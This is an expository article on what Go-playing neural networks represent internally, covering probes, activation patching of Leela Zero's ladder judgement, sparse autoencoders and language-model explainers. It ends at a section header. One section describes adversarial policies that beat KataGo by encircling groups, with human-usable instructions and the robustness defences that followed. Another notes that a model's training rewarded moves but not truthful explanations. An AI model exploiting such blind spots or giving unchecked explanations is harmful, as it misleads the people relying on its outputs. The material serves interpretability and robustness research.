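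A limited search up to October 2026 found no later test of KataGo against an exact endgame solver. *Some Talks on Algorithms in Combinatorial Games* (Müller, 2017), a web page with entries up to October 2025, lists more recent work from the group on solving games made of independent parts. One of those talks, *A Search-based Approach for Solving Sum Games* (Müller, Folkersen and colleagues, 2025), presents a general solver for such games. These projects improve the exact methods but don't compare them with newer Go networks.

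### Does KataGo know the exact score?

Husna and Müller's study doesn't answer this directly. They recorded KataGo's moves and, for selected positions, its win rates and other search statistics, but not its score estimates. C.3 provides indirect evidence. With perfect play, White wins there by half a point, so KataGo's win rate of about a third for White means it gives about a two-thirds probability to results that perfect play rules out.

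KataGo's estimate could still be a good forecast of its own games. The network learned from games KataGo played against itself, mistakes included, so it predicts how those games end, which isn't always how they would end with correct play. If KataGo playing itself would usually misplay C.3 to White's disadvantage, a low win rate for White is an accurate forecast. The score estimate has the same limitation.

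Predicting an exact score also requires knowing whether the score difference is odd or even. Wu observes that this is very hard for a network to learn on its own, so he supplies it as an input when KataGo predicts how likely each final score is. A forecast with the right pattern of odd and even scores therefore isn't evidence that the network worked the pattern out itself. Wu describes the input as mostly cosmetic, with little effect on playing strength.

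Egri-Nagy and Törmänen checked whether KataGo's score estimate was reliable. They started games with a komi that was fair by KataGo's estimate and picked each move after long analysis with the same program. The games consistently ended in draws. This shows that the estimate is stable, but the moves were also based on KataGo's analysis, so a systematic error could have gone unnoticed. Comparing its estimates with the solver's exact scores would avoid that problem.

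### Playing by a theory and representing one

Correct moves are weak evidence that a program has anything like the theory inside it, because search can find the same moves. In one position in Husna's set, with only three unsettled points, the weak network alone plays G9 and misses the only winning move, D7. Haque and colleagues call this a very simple error. In such small endgames, a search of 100 tries fixed some of the weak network's mistakes. The network's weights were the same in both tests, so it had not gained any knowledge.

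A network without search could also get many positions right by recognising familiar shapes. A network that represents temperatures approximately might still fail the puzzles, because they depend on differences of a fraction of a point. Or it might represent each area's temperature correctly but make mistakes when comparing the temperatures. We can't tell these possibilities apart by testing only the network's moves.

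Researchers could examine the network with a probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a lightweight classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. The probe would use the activations at the points of one area to predict that area's temperature, which the solver can calculate. The probe must be simple to avoid trivial results, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains. A sufficiently powerful probe could calculate the temperature itself from the arrangement of stones.

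Temperature is a better target than mean value to look for inside KataGo's network, because KataGo has no output for temperature. It already predicts who will own each point, and adding up those predictions over an area may come close to the area's mean value. Finding the mean inside the network might therefore reveal little more than the ownership map.

The test positions would have to distinguish temperature from simpler quantities that are easily confused with it. In {7 | {4 | 0}}, Black gets seven points by moving first. If White moves first and Black replies, Black gets four. Half the difference is 1½, but the temperature is 2½. A network that tracked only the results of alternating play in the area would contain 1½. Corridors separate the two quantities especially well, because half the difference is ½ at every length, while the temperature rises from ½ towards 1 as the corridor gets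 longer.

But a probe could learn to count the empty points in a corridor and convert that count into a temperature. Researchers would therefore need areas with different shapes but the same temperature, and areas of equal size with different temperatures. They should also check that the probe predicts temperature better than one trained on the policy output alone, because moves in hot areas often have a high policy probability.

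Another check is to train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses this control for a network that predicts moves in a board game. Probes recovered the state of the board from the trained network but not from the random one, which indicates that training produced the structure the probes detected.

The most informative positions would contain more areas than any the probe was trained on. For example, the probe might be trained on boards with up to five areas and tested on boards with 20. An area's temperature doesn't depend on what else is on the board, so an accurate internal value should stay the same. If the readings became inaccurate on boards with more areas, that would suggest the network never valued the areas separately. If they stayed accurate while the network chose wrong moves, the problem would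 be how it compares areas. Corridors longer than those in the probe's training set would test whether the readings follow the theory or only match familiar shapes.

Even if the probe reads temperature accurately, the network may not use that information to choose moves. To test this, researchers would have to change the activations and see how the policy responds. Suppose a board has one corridor of length 3, with a temperature of ¾, and one of length 4, with a temperature of ⅞, and the network correctly prefers the longer one. A researcher keeps the stones the same but shifts the activations at the shorter corridor in the direction that the probe associates with higher temperature. If the network uses temperature to choose between areas, its preference should switch when the reading for the shorter corridor passes ⅞. If the reading changes but the policy doesn't, the network probably doesn't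 use what the probe found to make the choice.

A successful intervention would be good evidence that KataGo had learned one of the theory's central quantities from its own games. It wouldn't show that the network had learned the whole theory, which needs infinitesimals to choose between some areas of equal temperature.

The finding wouldn't be new to Go players either, since mathematicians already know how to calculate temperatures. It would be useful as a test of the method, because researchers can check what they find against a known answer in the endgame, which they can't do for the opening. Two searches of research papers from 2024 onwards found no study that probes a Go network for temperature or mean value. The searches were narrow, so one may exist.

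## Which Go concepts have been found inside the networks?

Since 2017, people have found signs of familiar Go concepts inside the networks, though nobody seems to have tested one for the less familiar concept of temperature. The simplest method is to pick one channel, colour each point of the board by the channel's activation there, and see whether a Go player recognises the pattern.

### Wu's pictures of activations

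Before he built KataGo, David Wu trained small networks to predict the next move in human games. Their training included nothing about who won or by how much. In December 2017 he added a branch with 16 channels, which the network summarised over the whole board and then used to adjust its choice of move. KataGo's whole-board layers grew out of this idea. Wu looked at each of the 16 channels in various positions and could make sense of most of them:

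- Two lit up over the areas that one side or the other controlled.
- Four tracked the stage of the game. One of them, for example, followed the unfinished borders between territories.
- One lit up at any ko worth fighting over.
- Four marked areas where a move looked urgent, such as the surroundings of a weak group.
- Five responded to the last two moves, in ways he found hard to understand.

In a picture from a later network of the same kind, one channel forms a rough map of territory and correctly treats a dead white group as dead. The network was not trained on scores, but a map of territory helps it predict moves because people rarely play in areas that are settled. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu suggests that this helps explain why AlphaGo Zero gained so much from using one network for both policy and value. Learning to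 predict moves produces much of what the network needs to forecast the winner.

The four urgency channels are the closest match to temperature in these studies. Wu presumed that the network uses them to judge how much is at stake on the whole board and whether to play elsewhere. But he named the channels by eye and didn't compare them with calculated temperatures. A channel that is active near weak groups might be responding only to a shortage of liberties.

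The evidence that the network uses the ko channel is slightly better. Just after a player took a ko, the network suggested threats in distant parts of the board, which it didn't do when there was no ko. Its predictions also got worse when Wu removed the whole branch. He didn't report switching off the ko channel alone, which would have been a more direct test.

These networks learned only from human games, so their channels could hardly contain Go knowledge that was new to people. But the pictures show that a network can form recognisable concepts without anyone labelling them.

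### Which stones does an evaluation depend on?

In *Explaining AlphaGo* (2019), Ling, Ma and colleagues tried to show why a particular move is good, which a picture of one channel doesn't do. For each move, they looked for the stones already on the board that gave it its effect. They used the value network of ELF OpenGo, which had learned through self-play, and hoped that their maps of these stones would teach players something new.

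They first narrowed down the region that mattered. They trained "student" networks to imitate the value network's output while seeing only part of the board, either one of four overlapping 13 by 13 squares or one of nine overlapping 10 by 10 squares. Another network learned how much weight each region should have in a given position, so that

$$\hat y \approx \alpha_1y_1+\alpha_2y_2+\dots+\alpha_ny_n$$

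Here ŷ is the value network's output, yᵢ is the output of the student that sees region *i*, and αᵢ is the region's weight. If adding the new stone changes the student's output by Δyᵢ, then |αᵢΔyᵢ| measures how much of the stone's effect comes from that region.

The researchers then scored the other stones by how strongly each contributes to the same activations as the new stone. They ran the networks with and without the new stone, found which activations changed, and traced those activations back through the layers to the stones that contributed to them. They did this for the value network and for the student networks of the two most relevant regions, then added up the three resulting maps of scores.

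Go players suggested reasons for the scores, using ideas that any experienced player knows. In one position, they said that a high-scoring black stone was working with the new stone to escape, and that a high-scoring white stone was about to be captured. In another, they said that a black stone and the new one together split White's stones into two groups.

To check the maps, 4-dan players marked how strongly each stone was related to the new move. The average Jaccard similarity between their marks and the maps was 0.36, on a scale from 0 to 1. By the usual formula for weighted scores, that means slightly more than half of the total weight fell on the same stones. The players gave the maps an average rating of 3.7 out of 5, between "acceptable" and "good". The paper doesn't compare the maps with a simple map that highlights the stones nearest the new move, which might have done as well.

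This evaluation also works against the study's goal, because a map that revealed a relationship players didn't know about would agree less with their markings. Ling and colleagues accepted that the maps would differ somewhat from human judgement, but they had no way to tell a new insight from an error in their method.

*Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go* (Pang and Ito, 2021) similarly covers parts of the board and measures how the policy network's prediction changes. This shows which areas affect the predicted move, but a player still has to work out why they matter.

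### Reading Go terms from two networks

With a probe, researchers choose the concept first. They collect positions, label each one according to whether the concept is present, and record the network's activations in one layer. Then they fit a formula that predicts the label:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf g+b)}}$$

The list **g** contains the activations, and *p* is the predicted probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* but leaves the Go network unchanged. The probe is linear because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. If it predicts the labels of positions it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the concept in a fairly simple form.

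In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) took their labels from people's written comments on Go games. They collected 10,000 games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed the games of weaker players between 1994 and 2016. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words. The researchers labelled each position by which of the 30 most common Go terms appeared in its comment, and added 60 ordinary words for comparison.

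They tested two networks. One had learned to imitate human moves from 228,000 games and played at about 1 kyu. The other was ELF OpenGo's, used without search. For every word, they trained a separate probe on each layer and reported the best layer's result. Given one random position whose comment contains the word and another whose comment doesn't, the score is the chance that the probe gives the first a higher probability. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

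| Term | Human-move network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki (the opening) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Gote | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Sente | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up (towards the centre) | 0.56 | 0.58 |

Overall, Go terms were easier to predict than the ordinary words. They were also easier to predict from the trained human-move network than from a network of the same design with random weights.

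The highest scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because pincers, joseki and fuseki all belong mainly to the opening. A probe could do well partly by recognising that there are few stones on the board. One of the ordinary words, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues think it tends to appear alongside certain Go concepts, so a high score doesn't show that the network has a separate concept for the word.

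Low scores are just as hard to interpret, because the probes predict what a reviewer mentions, which can differ from what is on the board. Reviewers often leave out an eye that both players can see, or discuss a ko that never happens. The score of about 0.65 for *sente* could mean that the networks represent it poorly or that reviewers mention it inconsistently. Exact labels, such as temperatures from an endgame solver, would rule out the second explanation.

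Tomlin and colleagues also used computer rules to label four patterns: cuts, eyes, walls and ladders. A wall, for example, was a line of at least four adjacent stones of one colour. Scores for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 terms. The patterns were easiest to read in the early layers, as expected for facts that follow directly from the stones' positions, while the terms were easiest to read in the middle and later layers. The researchers take this as evidence that the networks form abstractions similar to the ones people write about.

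The scores for the two networks were very similar, with a correlation of 0.97, although one played like an amateur and the other belonged to ELF OpenGo, a far stronger program. Some of the differences may come from the networks' inputs, such as how they represent kos and liberties. The 30 terms therefore do little to explain why ELF OpenGo is stronger.

### A readable concept may go unused

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the network's moves. Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that either network uses the concepts they tested.

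*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) describes a study by Lovering and colleagues of a program that plays Hex, another board game. The study found that the program's network encoded which points were strategically irrelevant, but the program still played on them. From the probe's results alone, one might have concluded that the program would avoid those points.

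Researchers have tested whether a network trained to predict legal moves in Othello uses the board position it encodes. They altered the activations that represented a disc on one square, without changing the game record the network was given. The predicted moves then fitted the altered board, which *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* treats as strong evidence that the network was using its internal board. In Go, researchers have similarly tested how Leela Zero's network judges ladders.

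### Someone has to name the concept first

The other weakness, that probing can only find concepts specified in advance, matters more for finding new Go knowledge. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the concepts it probes for as rules that sort positions into fixed classes, so a person or a program must be able to do the sorting before a probe can be trained. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that probing in general can't find statements that nobody anticipated, because each statement needs its own probe.

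If a probe succeeds, researchers learn that the network encodes a distinction people could already make. If it fails, they don't learn what the network encodes instead.

The early 3-3 invasion is a good example. The Teaching Ladder closed in 2016, so its reviewers almost certainly did not learn from how AlphaGo played in the corner. The probes for "invasion" scored 0.70 and 0.72, but even a perfect score would only show that the activations predict when a reviewer mentions an invasion. Researchers could now label positions that suit AlphaGo's shortened sequence and train a probe to find them, but only because players have already learned the idea from AlphaGo's moves.

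A probe's mistakes may still suggest that people are using the wrong concept. In the Othello network, the first linear probes did badly at reading whether each square was black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Later work found a simpler encoding, in which the network represented each disc as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

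Something similar could happen with liberties in Go. Suppose a group has two liberties, but one is an eye and the opponent must make a connecting move before filling the other. Capturing the group then takes three moves. Wu expects networks to track something like this number, which he calls "fighting liberties", more closely than the literal count of two. A probe for the literal count would make errors in such positions, and those errors could lead researchers to the better concept.

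They would still have to notice what those positions had in common. Expert players already count liberties this way in a fight, so the discovery would add to knowledge of the network but not of Go. If no player knew the concept, perhaps nobody could recognise the pattern in the errors.

### Looking for features without labels

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need to choose concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a list of activations **x** from a small number of features:

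$$\mathbf x\approx \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i+\mathbf b$$

Each **d**ᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, fᵢ is how strongly the pattern is present in this position, and **b** is a constant. Training keeps most fᵢ at zero, so each position uses only a few features. Researchers then look at the positions where a feature is active and try to work out what it represents. *Position* (2025) recommends the method for discovering unknown concepts.

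*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to networks for chess and Othello. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used them to look for knowledge inside a superhuman chess program and reported interpretable features linked to the program's plans. One search up to October 2026 found no sparse autoencoder trained on a Go network.

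Sparse autoencoders might add little to Wu's inspection of single channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tried them on a network that solves box-pushing puzzles. Every interpretable feature they produced was already present in a single channel, and the channels matched the concepts as well or better. The study of Leela Zero also found interpretable channels that persist through the network. But a larger Go network could spread a concept over many channels, and a sparse autoencoder might then reveal it when pictures of individual channels don't.

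Naming the concept would still be a problem, but researchers would face it after finding the feature instead of before. In chess, McGrath and colleagues factored AlphaZero's activations without using labels, but most of the factors from the later layers remain uninterpreted. A new Go concept could be among a network's features and be just as hard to interpret.

### Language models that explain moves

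*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) uses a small adapter to feed KataGo's activations at all 361 points of the board into a language model. The language model is trained to predict what a human of a given rank would play, not to name Go concepts. The largest version matched the human move 48% of the time for 5-kyu players and 50% for 5-dan players, compared with 36% and 39% for a version that received only KataGo's top moves as text.

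The activations clearly help, but this is a modest finding because hundreds of numbers for every point contain far more information than a short list of moves. The language model in this test also outputs only a move, without a description of what was useful in the activations.

Other models do write explanations, but they learn from KataGo's outputs. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, LoGos, on 10 million positions with KataGo's recommended moves, continuations and win rates, plus 100,000 human comments. The smaller version picked one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1% of test positions, compared with 34.3% for the best general language model they tested. LoGos writes an analysis of the position before it chooses a move, but the last stage of training rewarded only good moves, accurate win rates and the required format. A response could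 therefore earn the full reward even if its explanation was wrong.

Chen and colleagues tested how well such a model understands atari, a threat to capture a group by leaving it with one liberty. They trained LoGos further on the Teaching Ladder comments, on labels from computer rules and on KataGo's win rates. Then they gave it 1,000 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one stone. A certain move was atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second. The model labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and called it atari in both in 58.1%.

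The wrong labels also coincided with bad choices. In the second position of each pair, the move was a serious mistake. When the model clearly preferred one move, it chose the mistake 91% of the time if it had wrongly labeled it atari, and half the time if it had correctly labeled it as not atari. These percentages come from only about 65 and 22 positions, because the model rarely showed a clear preference. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the label caused the choice. They also tested only one model, so the errors may partly come from their own additional training.

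Checking explanations automatically is difficult. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) measured how closely the wording of a model's explanations resembled that of real ones, which doesn't show whether they were true. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) pairs Teaching Ladder comments with KataGo's win rates, scores and ownership estimates, so a program can check the reasons in the comments against those numbers.

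In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) have language models write explanations as short computer programs. Each program checks whether a position has some property, or "motif". The researchers run it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions, as judged by KataGo, and keep it if the property is more common among the winning ones. They also reject most motifs that largely duplicate an existing one. People don't have to name the concepts in advance, and the method doesn't use KataGo's activations.

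Go players would recognise the motifs that Press and Golubev describe. One estimates territory from nearby stones, and another compares how many stones each side has in groups with only one or two liberties. The motifs may be familiar because the language models draw their suggestions from what people have already written about Go.

The motifs also do little to explain why one move is better than another. The researchers tested them on three groups of eight unseen positions: positions that followed the better move, positions that followed a worse one, and near misses in which a later mistake lost the advantage. A motif's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst. The best language model averaged 0.31, twice its score when simply asked for explanations, but answering yes or no at random would average about 0.35. In chess, sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with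 the engine's choice of move, so the score is somewhat informative. The Go result is still too low to suggest that the motifs capture why KataGo prefers its moves.

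## How do the networks judge ladders and living groups, and where do they go wrong?

In 2023 Haoxing Du, an intern at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to trace how Leela Zero's Go network decides whether to continue a ladder. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes this attempt, which goes a step beyond showing that a network contains a concept.

### One judgement in one network

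Most good moves in Go serve several purposes, so it is hard to know which part of a network's answer to trace. Ladders are simpler because the attacker should continue if the path is clear and stop if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, is in the way. Human beginners learn this quickly, but it has always been difficult for programs.

Du chose Leela Zero because KataGo already receives the answer as an input. Leela Zero gets only the stones from the last eight turns and the colour to move, so its network has to compute the rest.

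Du tested the largest Leela Zero network, with 40 blocks of 256 channels, on 50 pairs of boards with the search switched off. Both boards in a pair showed the start of the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one had a breaker. On average, the policy gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

To find where this difference arises, Du used activation patching. The network first processes the board with the breaker, and the researcher stores its activations. It then processes the clear board, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activations with the stored ones and lets the calculation continue from there. Du measured the effect on the probability *p* of the ladder move as

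$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{clear}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{clear}}}$$

The effect is 0% if overwriting the chosen place doesn't change the network's response and 100% if overwriting makes it respond as if the breaker were there.

Overwriting only channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%. Going by the averages above, that lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The overwrite changes 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the 40 blocks produce. Overwriting the next most important channel in the same way had an effect of 15.7%.

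The signal also appears almost as early as possible. Information can travel at most two points across the board per block, so in Du's example it needs at least four blocks to get from the breaker to the ladder move. By the fifth block, channel 118 already differs sharply between the two boards. The early blocks have almost no direct effect on the policy, so they must affect it through later blocks that use their output.

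Some other channels looked as if they were simulating the ladder, but Du found that they had no causal role in the judgement. Du concluded that the network uses simple rules of thumb, though someone who had only looked at pictures of the activations might have concluded that it simulates ladders. Du's explanation fits the boards in the study, but information can cross only about ten points in five blocks, so the network must need more of its blocks to detect a breaker in the opposite corner.

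### What the ladder study leaves unexplained

Channel 118 doesn't detect ladders. When Du moved one black stone so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. It may only detect that a stone stands in a certain direction. Some other part of the network has to detect the ladder, and Du didn't find out which.

It is also unclear how the network produces the signal. Du traced it to 154 channel-block combinations in the first four blocks, but their combined effect was only 31.5%, less than half that of channel 118. After those blocks, the signal spreads through so much of the network that Du didn't try to map the rest.

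The main analysis covers ladders that run from the upper right to the lower left. Two participants in a Redwood research programme, Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman, found a similar early channel for each of the other three directions. The network seems to have learned a separate detector for each of the four directions, whereas a player uses one concept for all of them.

Du also had to limit the ladders to two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less accurately. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games, since players almost never play a ladder out. A player who understands ladders would apply the same reasoning at any length.

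### Where the network stores its results

Each block of Leela Zero's network adds its results to the activations it receives, so it can refine them without starting again. To test how well information stays in place, Du took activations from different depths and fed them straight into the final layers that produce the policy. The result was recognisable as a Go board even after the first block. In two example positions, the most promising points after ten blocks were already close to the final choices, but the full policy only took shape after about 30.

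Information about a point therefore mostly stays at that point, and many channels keep the same role through much of the network. Some record where each player's stones are, and channel 166 looks like a rough draft of the policy from the first block onwards. Other channels change roles partway through.

Passing doesn't correspond to any point on the board, so the network stores information about it along the top edge. Just before the policy output, the network combines its channels into two grids that both resemble the policy. One of them is shifted down by a row, which frees the top row for information about passing.

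The second grid isn't shifted and also slightly influences the pass move, mainly through the third row from the bottom. Du therefore predicted that promising moves on that row would make the network more likely to pass. To test this, Du made an artificial position and tried it in four orientations. The probability of passing was two to three times as high when the promising moves were on that row.

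This is good evidence that Du had understood part of the network, because nobody would have guessed the result from watching it play. But Du found a flaw in the network, since rotating a Go board can't change whether passing is a good idea.

Leela Zero's network stores its forecast of the winner even more strangely. It combines its channels into a single grid, where the points that raise the forecast and the points that lower it form interlocking checkerboards. Image networks often produce such patterns when they skip or merge pixels, but Leela Zero's network does neither, and Du couldn't explain the pattern. The checkerboard has no meaning in Go, unlike the map of territory in Wu's 2017 pictures, which a player could recognise.

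### A weak player that beats KataGo

Ladders at least have a known answer that programmers can supply. In late 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a more serious error in how the networks judge whether a group is safe. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The program started with random weights and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but they didn't use its weights to design the attack.

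The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. When the researchers blocked early passes, the attacker lost every game. They then trained a second attacker, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo's network, and it learned to win by capturing a large group.

The attacker begins with a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones that connects back to itself, and the attacker gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the attacker captures the ring.

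The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 tries per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. With a million tries per move, KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games, and with ten million it lost 72%.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player. It ranked at about 17 kyu on a public Go server, which is a beginner's level, and a novice on the research team beat it. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges.

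People can use the same strategy. Wang and colleagues report that Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the server. He also won after giving the program nine handicap stones. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 tries per move.

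The online post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives instructions for other players. The small inner group doesn't have to live, as long as the program's ring around it can't break out to the rest of the board. The player then fills the ring's liberties while the program makes slack moves elsewhere.

These instructions count as a principle, and people learned them by studying a program's moves, without looking inside a network. But the strategy works only against opponents that misjudge the ring, so people learn more from it about the programs than about good play in Go.

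### Attempts to fix it

From December 2022, Wu had KataGo play some of its training games from circular positions he had chosen by hand. These made up 0.08% of training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker rarely won, even against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 tries, using a slightly different ring.

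Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. For the first, they trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. This program reached roughly the level of top human players when it searched deeply. The table shows how often circular attacks beat each network.

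| Network under attack | Tries per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, circular positions added | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
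| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research. The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because the researchers trained different attackers for different lengths of time.

In the repeated contest, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But changing the size or position of the ring, or the shape of the stones inside it, made the attack work again. People hardly notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against. The networks apparently learned to handle the versions they had trained against without learning a general defense.

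The defences still helped. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the network from the ninth round, using less than 5% of the computation that had gone into training that network. The attacker won 81% of games when the network had 512 tries per move, but only 4% when it had 4,096. The undefended KataGo of 2022 lost nearly every game with 4,096 tries.

Another attack, which didn't use rings, led KataGo to give away two stones, after which the rule against repeating a position stopped KataGo from recapturing. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 tries, but worked less well against deeper search. One of KataGo's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network had the information it needed.

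In the interview published by Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the circular positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because capturing races can combine different liberties, eye sizes and kos, sometimes among three or four groups, and added examples can't cover every combination. His view agrees with the 2024 results, but the newest network in those tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to current networks.

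### Counting around a loop

Wu has proposed an explanation for the error, which starts from the fact that convolutional layers link only nearby points. He suggests that the network counts a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If stone *i* touches $a_i$ liberties, it passes on

$$m_i=a_i+m_{i-1}$$

where $m_{i-1}$ is the total it receives from the stone before it. Suppose four stones in a line touch 2, 1, 1 and 2 different liberties. The running total is 2, then 3, then 4, then 6, which is correct.

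A ring has no first or last stone, so a total passed from stone to stone can include the same liberties more than once. If the ring has six liberties, the total reaches 12 after two circuits and 18 after three. A programmer would prevent this by keeping a list of the stones already counted. A network would need a more complicated method, which would rarely help. Wu estimates that large rings in danger occur in fewer than one game in 1,000. Small rings, such as the stones around an eye, are common, but a few layers can cover the whole shape at once.

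In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu says that the network probably miscounts eyes in the same way, and recommends studying eyes first. If the network counts part of an eye several times, it may treat the group as having two eyes. Groups with two eyes live whatever surrounds them, so the network would be almost certain that the ring is safe. A group with many liberties can still lose a capturing race, so miscounted eyes explain KataGo's extreme confidence better than miscounted liberties do. KataGo also has less need to count liberties, because its inputs already mark the groups that have few.

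There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. The change breaks the ring but doesn't affect which groups live, how many liberties they have or what the best moves are. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, and all three badly misjudged circular groups.

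These tests don't show that the networks count anything repeatedly. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea but called it a hypothesis "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

Wang and colleagues also looked inside KataGo's network. In layer 26, about two thirds of the way through, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board when the researchers broke a ring. The same channels differed between the original network and one that had trained on circular positions. These channels didn't change when the researchers moved a stone near a ring that was already broken.

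These channels clearly respond to intact rings, but the researchers warn that the error may begin elsewhere. The original and retrained networks already differ noticeably from about layer 21, and the researchers didn't patch the channels to see whether the evaluation would change. To confirm Wu's idea, someone would have to find a running total that grows around the ring, then show that correcting it makes the network detect the danger.

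Du didn't study circular groups. In the discussion of Wu's hypothesis, Du said that a group of colleagues had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but didn't get very far. None of these studies confirms repeated counting inside a network, though later work may have.

The vision transformer makes the same mistake even though it doesn't have to pass information between neighbouring points, which is evidence against one part of Wu's explanation. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause. The result doesn't rule out repeated counting, because a transformer could still learn to add up counts from stone to stone. But it removes Wu's main reason for expecting repeated counting, and makes the rarity of large rings in self-play a more likely cause.

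In the Go Magic interview, Wu says people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake. He points to the rule of thumb for spotting false eyes, which fails for groups that live by forming a ring. This explains why a network might learn a rule that is wrong for rings, but it can't explain the attack by itself. The false-eye rule would make a network treat a living ring as dead, whereas the attack depends on KataGo treating a dying ring as safe.

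### Errors that players could learn

There is plenty of evidence that the networks rely on rules of thumb, even though the explanation for the rings is unconfirmed. Leela Zero judges ladders less accurately when their length is unusual. In his comment on Du's study, Wu points to positions where Leela Zero fails to detect that the opponent is about to capture a large group. He concludes that the network has learned many overlapping rules that almost always work, but no general method for counting liberties.

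Suppose Wu is right about eyes, and researchers had found the network's rule before 2022. They might have taught players to follow a group from stone to stone, add up its eyes and treat it as safe once the total reached two. By Wu's estimate of how rare large rings are, this would have worked in more than 99.9% of games. Checking the rule against the network's evaluations wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the network uses the same faulty rule to evaluate rings.

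More search would have exposed the error in some positions. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker, each at the last point where KataGo could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 tries, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. In five positions from games against the stronger attacker, however, it still chose losing moves after a billion tries.

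Players could have found this error without the program, since a person who has played for a few months can often see that the ring is in danger. They would have no such advantage with an unfamiliar rule about the opening. They would have to test it in positions chosen to break it, because a rule that fails only in rare cases looks sound in ordinary games.

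## Has anyone taught people something new taken from a program's internals?

In 2023, two research teams, one working on Go and the other on chess, set out to teach expert players something that a superhuman program's network had learned. Both looked for ideas that nobody had named in advance, which ordinary probes can't find. Only the chess team tested whether the players improved.

### Splitting an evaluation among the stones

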